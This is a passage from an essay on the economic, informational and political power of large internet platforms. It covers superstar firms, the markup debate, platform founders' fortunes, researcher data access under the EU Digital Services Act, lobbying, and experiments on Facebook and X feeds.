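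College students are not typical of all users, and four weeks without an app is different from a world where it was never invented. Still, the central finding held up in the version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025. If the service in the opening example is a social network, the $293.4 billion could therefore be far too high. Some of the $100 that each user reports would be compensation for being the only one to leave, a disadvantage that the network itself created. The owners' $6.6 billion would not change. The result does not apply to search or maps, where a person loses little when other people use the service.

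### Superstar firms

The strongest evidence that business income has become more concentrated covers the whole economy. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used American census records on firms in six sectors from 1982 to 2012 and found that sales had become more concentrated in the largest firms in most industries. In retail, for example, the four largest firms' share of sales in an average industry grew by about 2.3 percentage points every five years.

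Autor and colleagues linked this to a decline in the labour share, the part of the value a business adds that goes to its workers. The largest firms in an industry usually produce more per worker and pay out a smaller share in wages. Suppose two firms add the same amount of value, and one pays 70 percent of it to workers while the other pays 40 percent. Together they pay 55 percent. If customers move to the second firm until it produces 80 percent of the combined value, the combined labour share drops to 46 percent, although neither firm has changed its own share. They found that most of the decline happened this way. In manufacturing, when the top four firms' share of an industry rose by 10 percentage points over five years, the labour share fell by about 1.5 points.

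Platforms explain part of this trend but not most of it. Autor and colleagues mention network effects as a reason for the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon, but one of their main examples is Walmart, which spent heavily on software to track its supplies. They also doubt that weak competition policy was the main cause. Concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators acted more aggressively against large firms, and the industries that became more concentrated also became more productive. If they are right, stricter enforcement would probably have slowed the trend without stopping it.

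### The dispute over markups

A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup among American listed companies rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. At those rates, something that cost $10 to produce would have sold for $12.10 in 1980 and $16.10 in 2016. The typical company's markup hardly changed. The average rose because companies that already had high markups raised them further, and because customers moved to those companies.

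Companies don't publish the cost of one more unit, so economists have to estimate it. De Loecker and colleagues used this formula:

markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ cost of goods sold)

The output elasticity is the percentage by which a company's production grows when it uses 1 percent more of the inputs it can easily adjust. If a company has an output elasticity of 0.85, sales of $150 million and direct costs of $100 million, its ratio of price to cost is 1.275, a markup of 27.5 percent.

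A company with large fixed costs, such as a search engine, needs a high markup just to break even, so a high markup doesn't prove that a company is overcharging. De Loecker and colleagues therefore also calculated profits after all costs, including overheads and capital. These profits rose from about 1 percent of sales to about 8 percent, so overheads could not explain the whole increase in markups.

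Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment under the same title, found that the original code left out 27 percent of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most of these came from companies that did not report selling and administrative expenses separately, as accounting rules allow. At various times these companies have included Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS. With the observations restored, most of the increase in the average markup came from finance companies. The method exaggerates their markups because it counts the interest they earn as sales but usually leaves out the interest they pay. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, had an estimated markup of 2,130 percent in 2016. Without the finance companies, the average markup rose only from just below 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent in 2016.

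De Loecker and his co-authors replied that a few pharmaceutical companies were distorting the new results. Benkard and colleagues then excluded the entire pharmaceutical industry and found little difference. De Loecker and Eeckhout's later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintains that markups and profits have risen since 1980 in the United States and around the world. Baker and Scott Morton also defend the broader claim that market power has grown, arguing that several studies with different methods point the same way. Miller's *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (2024) is more sceptical and notes that concentration may be falling in narrowly defined markets.

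The critics have seriously weakened the 61 percent figure as evidence that markups rose across the whole economy, but their own results support part of the original finding. Sales moved towards companies with high markups, and the highest markups rose, though by about half as much as De Loecker and colleagues had reported. Among companies that stayed in business, markups fell on average, which is hard to explain if competition was weakening everywhere.

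### Fortunes and shares

The founders of the large platforms are among the richest people in the world. In March 2025 *Forbes* estimated that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was worth $216 billion, Jeff Bezos of Amazon $215 billion, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, $144 billion and $138 billion. The four fortunes totaled $713 billion, though they rise and fall by tens of billions with share prices.

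A company's owners can gain fortunes of this size from a small share of the value it creates, because its share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. If investors pay 25 times yearly profit for the company in the opening example, its $6.6 billion a year makes it worth $165 billion, and each of its ten owners has $16.5 billion. The founders only needed to keep their shares, without receiving that money as income or taking it from users.

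The stock market has also become more concentrated. The ten largest companies made up about two-fifths of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at the end of 2025, compared with about a fifth ten years earlier. This is a poor measure of platform wealth, because the ten include the chip company Nvidia and because investors were paying for expected profits from AI. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold directly or through funds. When the shares of a search engine company rise, most of the gain to American households therefore goes to people who were already well off, although people in every income group use the search engine.

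### Wages and jobs

Most people earn their living from wages, so the internet's effect on pay could matter more for inequality than the fortunes of a few founders. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) compared American counties between 1995 and 2000, when businesses were adopting the internet quickly. It used data on nearly 87,000 companies with more than 100 employees, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012), and looked at advanced uses of the internet rather than simple ones like email.

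Businesses adopted the technology almost everywhere, but it was associated with substantially faster wage growth in only 163 of about 3,000 counties. These counties already had large populations, high incomes, educated workers and many companies that relied on information technology. Wages there rose by 28 percent, compared with 20 percent elsewhere, and in their working paper Forman and colleagues attributed more than half of the gap to advanced internet use. The study can't fully rule out other causes, such as the technology boom of the late 1990s.

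Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad were better able to isolate the effect of broadband in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015). The Norwegian government was extending broadband across the country, but limited funds meant that some municipalities got it years before others, so the researchers could compare similar workers and firms with and without access. When broadband became available to another 10 percent of a municipality, the wages of skilled workers rose by about 0.2 percent, while unskilled workers did slightly worse. This is probably because broadband helped skilled workers with analysis and other non-routine tasks, and replaced some of the routine work of unskilled workers.

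The results from Africa were more encouraging for people with less education. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied the arrival of undersea internet cables, which reached different countries at different times. They compared places close to the land network that carried the new connection with places further away, before and after each cable arrived. In three datasets covering 12 countries, they found that the chance of having a job rose by 3.1 percent in South Africa and by 6.9 and 13.2 percent in the two other groups of countries. Less educated workers gained too, and the new jobs did not seem to displace jobs in other areas.

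That finding is now in doubt. David Roodman re-examined the study in 2024 and found that most of its results did not hold up when he located the survey sites differently or changed how close to a cable a place had to be to count as connected. The Norwegian result is more secure, but it comes from one rich country with strong unions and a generous welfare state.

These three studies are evidence that the internet rewarded educated workers more than others, at least in rich countries. They can't show that a few dominant platforms were responsible, because they are about internet access and business use, and these effects could have been much the same if there had been fifty search engines instead of one.

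### Inequality across the United States

Economists agree that income and wealth in the United States are very unequal, but they disagree about how much more unequal they have become. In 2018, Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income rose from about 11 percent in 1980 to about 20 percent in 2014. In 2024, Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists, found a much smaller increase, and almost none after counting taxes and government benefits. The two teams disagree mainly about how to divide income that does not appear on tax returns, including income people hide from the tax authorities.

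The dispute over wealth is about which rates of return to assume. Saez and Zucman estimated people's wealth from the investment income they report. If bonds pay 2 percent on average, someone with $20,000 in interest must own $1 million in bonds. But if rich people earn 4 percent, the same interest implies only $500,000. Saez and Zucman estimated that the richest 0.1 percent of Americans held 22 percent of all household wealth in 2012, up from 7 percent in the late 1970s. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick allowed for higher returns at the top and put the share at about 15 percent in 2016, which cuts the increase since 1980 roughly in half.

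Even on the higher estimates, most of the increase in the top 1 percent's share of income had happened by 2000, when Google was still a small company and Facebook did not exist. The superstar pattern began in the 1980s. Search engines and social media therefore did not start these trends, though platforms could still have kept them going.

American households owned about $170 trillion in early 2025, of which the four platform founders held about 0.4 percent. If the top 0.1 percent of households had 15 percent of the total, the founders held less than 3 percent of that group's wealth. Other shareholders and well-paid employees also gained, so the platforms' full effect on inequality was larger. But most of the wealth at the top came from other businesses, and the country would still be very unequal without the fortunes made from Google, Amazon and Facebook.

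## Knowledge: what platforms know that users, researchers and governments do not

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers pay them well partly because both companies know a lot about the people who see the ads. Unlike money, knowledge can be shared without anyone having less of it, so critics mostly object to the asymmetry between what platforms know and what others know, rather than to the concentration of knowledge.

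### Three gaps in knowledge

Critics most often mention what platforms know about people. Platforms record what their users search for, watch, click and buy, and even trivial records can be revealing. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook Likes of 58,000 volunteers to predict traits such as their political party. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. Users can download their own records from Facebook or Google, but this gives them little of what the platforms know, because the platforms make predictions by comparing each person with millions of others.

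Platforms also know how their own systems work. Facebook gives each post a score to decide who sees it, and from 2017 an emoji reaction such as "angry" counted five times as much as a like. The public learned this in October 2021, when the *Washington Post* reported it from leaked documents. By then Facebook's data scientists had found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the company had cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

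The third gap is in knowledge of effects, such as whether a service makes teenagers unhappy. A platform can study this by changing the service for some users and comparing them with the rest. Outsiders need the company's help to do the same, or enough money to pay people to change their habits.

Closing one of these gaps may not close the others. When Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, users learned something about how the system worked but nothing about what the company knew about them. A strict privacy law could limit what companies know about people but make it harder for researchers to study the platforms' effects.

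Zuboff (2022), in *Democracy Can Still End Big Tech’s Dominance Over Our Lives*, asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. Her answer to all three is the largest technology companies, which nobody elected. Meta, for example, decides who knows when it closes a tool that researchers rely on. A parliament can take over part of that decision by ordering Meta to open its records.

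Zuboff also cites a leaked Facebook document that describes the company's AI system as producing six million behavioural predictions per second, or about 518 billion a day. That is roughly 350 a day for each of the 1.5 billion people who used Facebook daily when the document leaked in 2018. Most were probably guesses about whether someone would click on a particular post or advertisement. The figure does not show how accurate the predictions were.

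### The comparison with used cars

Economists have studied unequal knowledge since George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which is about used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars won't accept less than $8,000, they leave the market. Buyers realise that only bad cars remain and offer $4,000. Good cars go unsold, although buyers would pay enough for them if they could tell which ones were good.

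Social media users have a similar problem when they can't tell how a feed affects them. If a company spends money on making its feed less harmful and users don't notice, it gains no users, so competition does little to reward it. Akerlof suggested that guarantees, brand names and licences help buyers judge quality. Independent audits could help users judge platforms in the same way.

Platforms differ from Akerlof's used-car market in other ways. Buyers' ignorance hurts honest sellers in his market, while platforms have kept billions of users who pay nothing and often stay because their friends do. A used-car dealer knows more than the customer about the car, but a platform also knows about the customer. It can use that knowledge to recommend something the customer will like, or to help a seller work out the highest price the customer would accept.

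### Facebook's experiments on its users

*A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), by Robert Bond and colleagues, describes an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million adult users on the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010. About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

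The researchers then compared 6.3 million users with public voting records, using a procedure described in *Yahtzee* that matched people in groups to keep individuals anonymous. People who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without pictures made no measurable difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 additional votes, including those of friends whom the message reached only indirectly. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in turnout (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

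The study of emotions was smaller but caused far more anger. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The researchers counted words and did not measure moods, so the effect on how people felt is uncertain. Participants did not know about the experiment, and Facebook relied on its general data policy for consent. The journal later published an expression of concern about this.

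Both experiments had small effects, but they show how much better placed Facebook is than outside researchers to measure such effects. An academic would struggle to recruit even a few thousand people for such a study, which would be too few to detect changes this small. Facebook could include tens of millions in a day. There is no evidence that Facebook showed the voting message only to people likely to support one party, but it could have, and outsiders would have had great difficulty noticing.

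### Internal research and court documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021 and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and American authorities. The best-known finding, from a slide on Instagram research, was that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that most of them thought Instagram helped or made no difference.

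Facebook was right about who the figure covered. The research also relied on teenagers' beliefs about what caused their feelings, which are weak evidence of the actual causes. The documents are stronger evidence that the company kept troubling findings from the public. Other documents described XCheck, a programme that exempted some prominent users from normal enforcement of the rules. It covered 5.8 million people in 2020, while Facebook was telling the public that its rules applied to everyone.

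A court filing by school districts and other plaintiffs, made public in November 2025, describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study Meta conducted with the research company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then cancelled further work and hid the result, while Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

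Outside researchers had already found something similar. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The public therefore had good evidence of a small harm without Meta's records, but getting it required an expensive experiment.

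At a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, lawyers for a young woman suing Meta and YouTube presented another internal study, Project MYST. It surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. Meta has promoted parental controls as a way to protect teenagers. In August, Meta agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement of claims that it had harmed young users. The settlement, which still needed court approval, includes default time limits for American teenagers. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) asks who outside the company will be able to check whether such measures work.

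Leaks and lawsuits are a poor way to learn what platforms know. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging documents, and the public sees them years after the events. Leaks and lawsuits also give companies a reason not to study harm, because others can use the findings against them.

### How researchers lost access

Researchers used to get more data from the companies. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) studied the spread of emotions by observing a random sample of Twitter users for a week in 2014, without changing anyone's feed. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. The following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) concludes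 that companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, adds that chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company see each conversation.

Platforms had some reason to be cautious about sharing data with researchers, because wider access had already harmed users' privacy. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed his app, but Facebook's rules also let it collect information about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Privacy concerns do not explain why Meta closed CrowdTangle, which covered public posts.

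### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union responded with a legal right of access. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these companies must assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits, publish a database of advertisements and explain their algorithms to regulators. They can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* describes the DSA as a response to an enormous information gap between regulators and the companies they regulate.

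Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under paragraph 12, in force since 2023, they can ask a platform for data that is already public on its site, such as posts, in a form that computers can collect. Under paragraph 4, in full effect since October 2025, they can request data that only the company has, such as moderation records and logs of what users saw (Ohme and Seiling, *Finally, Access*, 2026).

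The route for researchers to get public data has worked unevenly. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined the Commission's decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. For the first five months X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. The Commission ruled that access must be free, that researchers need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that X can't forbid qualified researchers from using software to collect public data themselves.

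Other platforms are more open than X. Figures on the research blog Snurblog suggest that TikTok has approved about three quarters of researchers' applications, while X has rejected about the same share. Even so, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta were both restricting researchers too much. Meta denied breaking the law, and TikTok argued that easier access could conflict with European privacy rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

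To get private data, researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, and for most of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves the request, it sends it to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes on grounds such as trade secrets or security.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) tried this route on the day the application portal opened, as they describe in *If at first you don't succeed*. They requested TikTok data on paid political content around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven criteria. They had not even proved that they worked at universities, because they had sent documents in a language the regulator did not use. They accept part of the blame and agree that such sensitive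 data needs strict safeguards. But they now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start, which few researchers can easily do.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Researchers had therefore received no private data through this route almost a year after it opened.

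The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires companies to publish risk reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found both useful details and large omissions in them. TikTok disclosed that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear how many it had missed. Regulators can demand more information than the reports contain. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU. Meta can still contest the findings.

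### Whether knowing people means controlling them

The best-known evidence for Zuboff's view that companies can steer people's behaviour is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. In one experiment, they showed Facebook advertisements for beauty products to women whose Likes suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. Women who saw an advertisement written for their personality were about 50 percent more likely to buy something than women who saw one written for the opposite personality. The campaign reached 3.1 million people but led to only 390 purchases. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out that Facebook's software had chosen which people in each group saw the advertisements, so the women who saw different advertisements may also have differed in other ways.

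Detailed knowledge about people may add little even when targeting works. In one of the studies in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues found that choosing political messages to suit the recipient was at least 70 percent more persuasive on average than other strategies. Most of that advantage came from one of the two issues they tested. They found no further gain from using more than one fact about each person. A campaign that knew only someone's party could do about as well as one that also knew their age and sex.

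Advertisers may also pay for influence they don't get. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis persuaded eBay to stop buying search advertisements that appeared when people typed its name. Almost all of those people reached eBay anyway through the free results below. The advertisements had seemed effective because they were shown to people who already meant to visit the site.

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' sales pitch too seriously, since they have good reason to exaggerate their influence to advertisers. In his view, targeting mostly finds people who already want something. If 1 percent of the public needs a refrigerator, and 5 percent of those people will buy the brand they see advertised, showing the advertisement to a million random people sells 500 refrigerators. If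 data can identify a million people of whom 20 percent need one, the same advertisement sells 10,000 without changing what anyone wants. Doctorow believes the companies' real power comes from monopoly, and he would break them up and make it easier for users to leave.

Evgeny Morozov, reviewing Zuboff's book in *The Baffler* in 2019, objected that she attributes too much of companies' behaviour to a special drive to collect data. He argued that ordinary competition for growth and market share could explain most of it. He also argued that her theory gives her little reason to object to a company that dominates its market by charging customers instead of watching them.

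In New Left Review, Rob Lucas takes up Morozov's point that Zuboff's language of theft and dispossession is misleading, because data is not scarce and a company that records what someone does has not taken the data away from them. Lucas also doubts that anyone can separate "behavioral surplus" from the data that improves a service, because a company can use the same search record for both. He argues that perfect control would be self-defeating, because no platform could guarantee a family's $2,000 holiday budget to both an airline and a cruise company. Advertisers will pay for predictions that improve their chances of a sale, but each further improvement is worth less.

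Zuboff's supporters can answer that experiments usually measure one message over a short time, while a platform can adjust what people see for years. Small effects might add up, or they might fade as people get used to the techniques. The companies hold most of the data that could settle this, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much power platforms gain from what they know about people. On present evidence, platforms can slightly shift the behaviour of large groups, perhaps enough to decide a close election, but they can't reliably make a particular person do something.

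Lucas thinks unequal knowledge becomes dangerous mainly where people can't avoid its effects. Someone can ignore a shoe advertisement, but not a police file or a ranking that decides whether they get a loan. He faults Zuboff for paying too little attention to governments, which collected data on their citizens long before Google existed and have since used the companies' records. A rule that moved data from platforms to the state could therefore increase the danger.

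### What the internet made public

The internet has also spread a great deal of knowledge, and some of it reduced the kind of asymmetry that Akerlof described. Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee found in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (2002) that websites showing customers what different companies charged for life insurance lowered the price of simple policies by 8 to 15 percent.

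Free publishing has helped experts as well. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned new Wikipedia articles on chemistry and published a random half of them. Later research papers borrowed more wording from the published articles than from the unpublished ones. Researchers in poorer countries, whose libraries can't afford many journals, seemed to benefit most from free sources.

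Because of these gains, people know more than they used to, but companies may still know more about people than people know about companies. Someone who looks up the symptoms of a disease learns about it within seconds, while the search engine's owner learns that this person may be ill.

Wikipedia gives its readers knowledge without gaining the same advantage over them. It sells no advertising, publishes the edit history of every article, and, within 90 days, deletes most of the personal data it collects about readers. But it depends on donations and volunteers, and nobody has yet funded a search engine on Google's scale that way.

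## Political power: what platforms took and what they dispersed

Wealth and knowledge give a company ways to influence politics, but having them doesn't mean it succeeds. Platform companies could gain political power by shaping the laws that apply to them, controlling what people see and say, or owning systems that governments can't do without. The internet has also given power to protesters, new parties and others who had little before, so the companies may have gained power without everyone else losing it.

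### Influence over the law

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, adds up these reports for eight large technology, AI and social media companies and finds that they spent $71 million in 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million of that, its highest total in any year, and hired 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, about $900,000 less than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). AI companies still spend much less, although Anthropic's $1.97 million in the second quarter was a record for the company (Issue One, 2026).

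The digital industry's declared spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. The 23 in the technology sector declared €73 million, more than those in finance (€66.75 million) or energy (€52 million). Both counts come from campaign groups and rely on companies' own declarations to a register that contains many errors.

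These amounts are tiny for the companies. Meta's $26.29 million is about 16 cents for every $1,000 of its $164 billion in 2024 revenue. Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to results. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, spent a record $10.4 million on American lobbying in 2024, the year Congress passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. In 2025 ByteDance spent a fifth less and did much better. President Trump kept delaying the deadline, then brokered a sale to investors including the software company Oracle.

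Access to officials may matter more than spending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen EU rules on data protection and AI. While drafting it, the Commission held five workshops, where 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil society organisations. LobbyControl argues that the proposal closely follows the industry's demands. But Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had already criticised the same laws in an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness, so the Commission might have proposed something similar even if fewer lobbyists had attended.

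Companies also pay for voices that seem independent. Shortly after Draghi's report, Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws".

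Election spending is harder to blame on platforms. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, but he made most of his fortune from electric cars and rockets and later used it to buy a platform.

### Control over public speech

The owner of a social network can remove speakers, change how many people see them, or sell the network to someone with different views. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Twitter and Facebook suspended his accounts while he was still president. Many people agreed with the decision, but no court or election authority took part in it.

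Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, restored Trump's account within a month and later renamed the service X. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had complained when his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Engineers then changed the ranking software to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. He endorsed Trump on X in July 2024. Newspaper owners have long backed candidates, but readers can see a newspaper's front page and compare it with another paper's. X shows each user a different feed, so a user can't easily tell whether a post is at the top because friends liked it or because the owner wanted it there.

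Governments can also influence who controls a network. The forced sale of TikTok gave Trump a say in who would own one of the country's largest social networks. A politician who can choose a platform's owner may have as much power over speech as the owner.

### Governments that depend on private systems

Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, kept Ukrainian forces connected after Russia's invasion in 2022. That year he refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said he had not wanted his company to be complicit in a major act of war. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud storage and AI services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

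In both cases a company limited what a state's armed forces could do. Neither service is a platform in the sense used in this debate, since a satellite connection or a rented server does not bring groups of users together. A government can also reduce this kind of dependence by paying for a second supplier, but it can't do this with a social network, because people need the one their friends already use.

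### Platform creep

Chinmayi Arun's *Restricting Platform Creep* (2026) argues that lawyers miss much of the power of "super platforms" by studying one kind of power at a time. Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, uses the term for companies whose influence reaches beyond their own services, and her main cases are Facebook, TikTok and Twitter. Platform creep is the gradual growth of that influence in three areas. The companies increasingly use algorithms and AI to control how people communicate and form groups. They gain influence over institutions that produce knowledge, such as the press and universities. They also shape the laws and public debates about their own regulation.

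The three can reinforce each other. Suppose a newspaper gets half its readers through a social network. If the network demotes news, the newspaper loses income and may have to lay off its technology reporter. The network's owner then faces less scrutiny when lobbying against a new law. If the law fails, the owner can keep demoting news.

Arun concludes that regulations tend to fail if they don't account for all three. Competition law can shrink one company without changing the industry's habits, and rules on how platforms operate leave the platforms' political influence intact. This is a useful warning about partial remedies, but it sets a very high standard. Most laws in any field don't deal with an industry's products, its effect on culture and its lobbying all at once, and some of them still work.

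### What the research on democracy covers

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of the evidence, covering 496 articles on digital media and politics. Most linked greater use of digital media to more political participation and, less consistently, to more political knowledge. Most also linked it to lower trust in institutions, more polarization and more support for populists. The benefits appeared mostly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mostly in Europe and the United States.

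Only 24 of the articles used methods that can separate cause from correlation. People who already distrust their government may spend more time online looking for others who agree, which would show up in a simple survey as a link between the internet and distrust. The results of those 24 pointed in broadly the same directions as the rest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that a later team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed its findings. But both teams counted how many results pointed each way without measuring the size of the effects, so a hundred studies that found a tiny effect would look the same as a hundred that found a huge one.

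### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Academics and Meta researchers ran the largest experiments during the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis.

In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party had not changed significantly. Related experiments reduced the number of reshared posts or of posts from politically like-minded sources, and these did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us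 overblown?*

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to deactivate for one week. Deactivating either service for the longer period reduced political participation, mainly online, but had effects close to zero on polarization, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. Deactivating Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, though the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

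These results count against the idea that Facebook was quickly turning its users into extremists, but they don't rule out larger effects over a longer time. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about one in 530 ended up in the main sample. Participants also left Facebook while almost everyone else in the country stayed on it. If Facebook had led politicians to make angrier speeches, people who deactivated their accounts would still have heard those speeches on television.

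### Experiments on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They did not need the company's help because X let users choose between the two.

About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. When the researchers moved some of them to the ranked feed, their views became more conservative on several issues. For example, 25 percent of those moved thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Forty-one percent of those moved did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was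 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

Switching off the ranked feed made no difference for people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom they followed. Participants who moved to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If so, the Facebook experiments may have found nothing because they switched off the algorithm after it had had its effect. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may react unusually strongly to a ranked one.

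Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts, 3 percent more liberal posts and 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations. This doesn't prove that Musk ordered a conservative tilt, because earlier researchers had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought Twitter. Software that promotes whatever gets the most replies can favour one side without anyone intending it.

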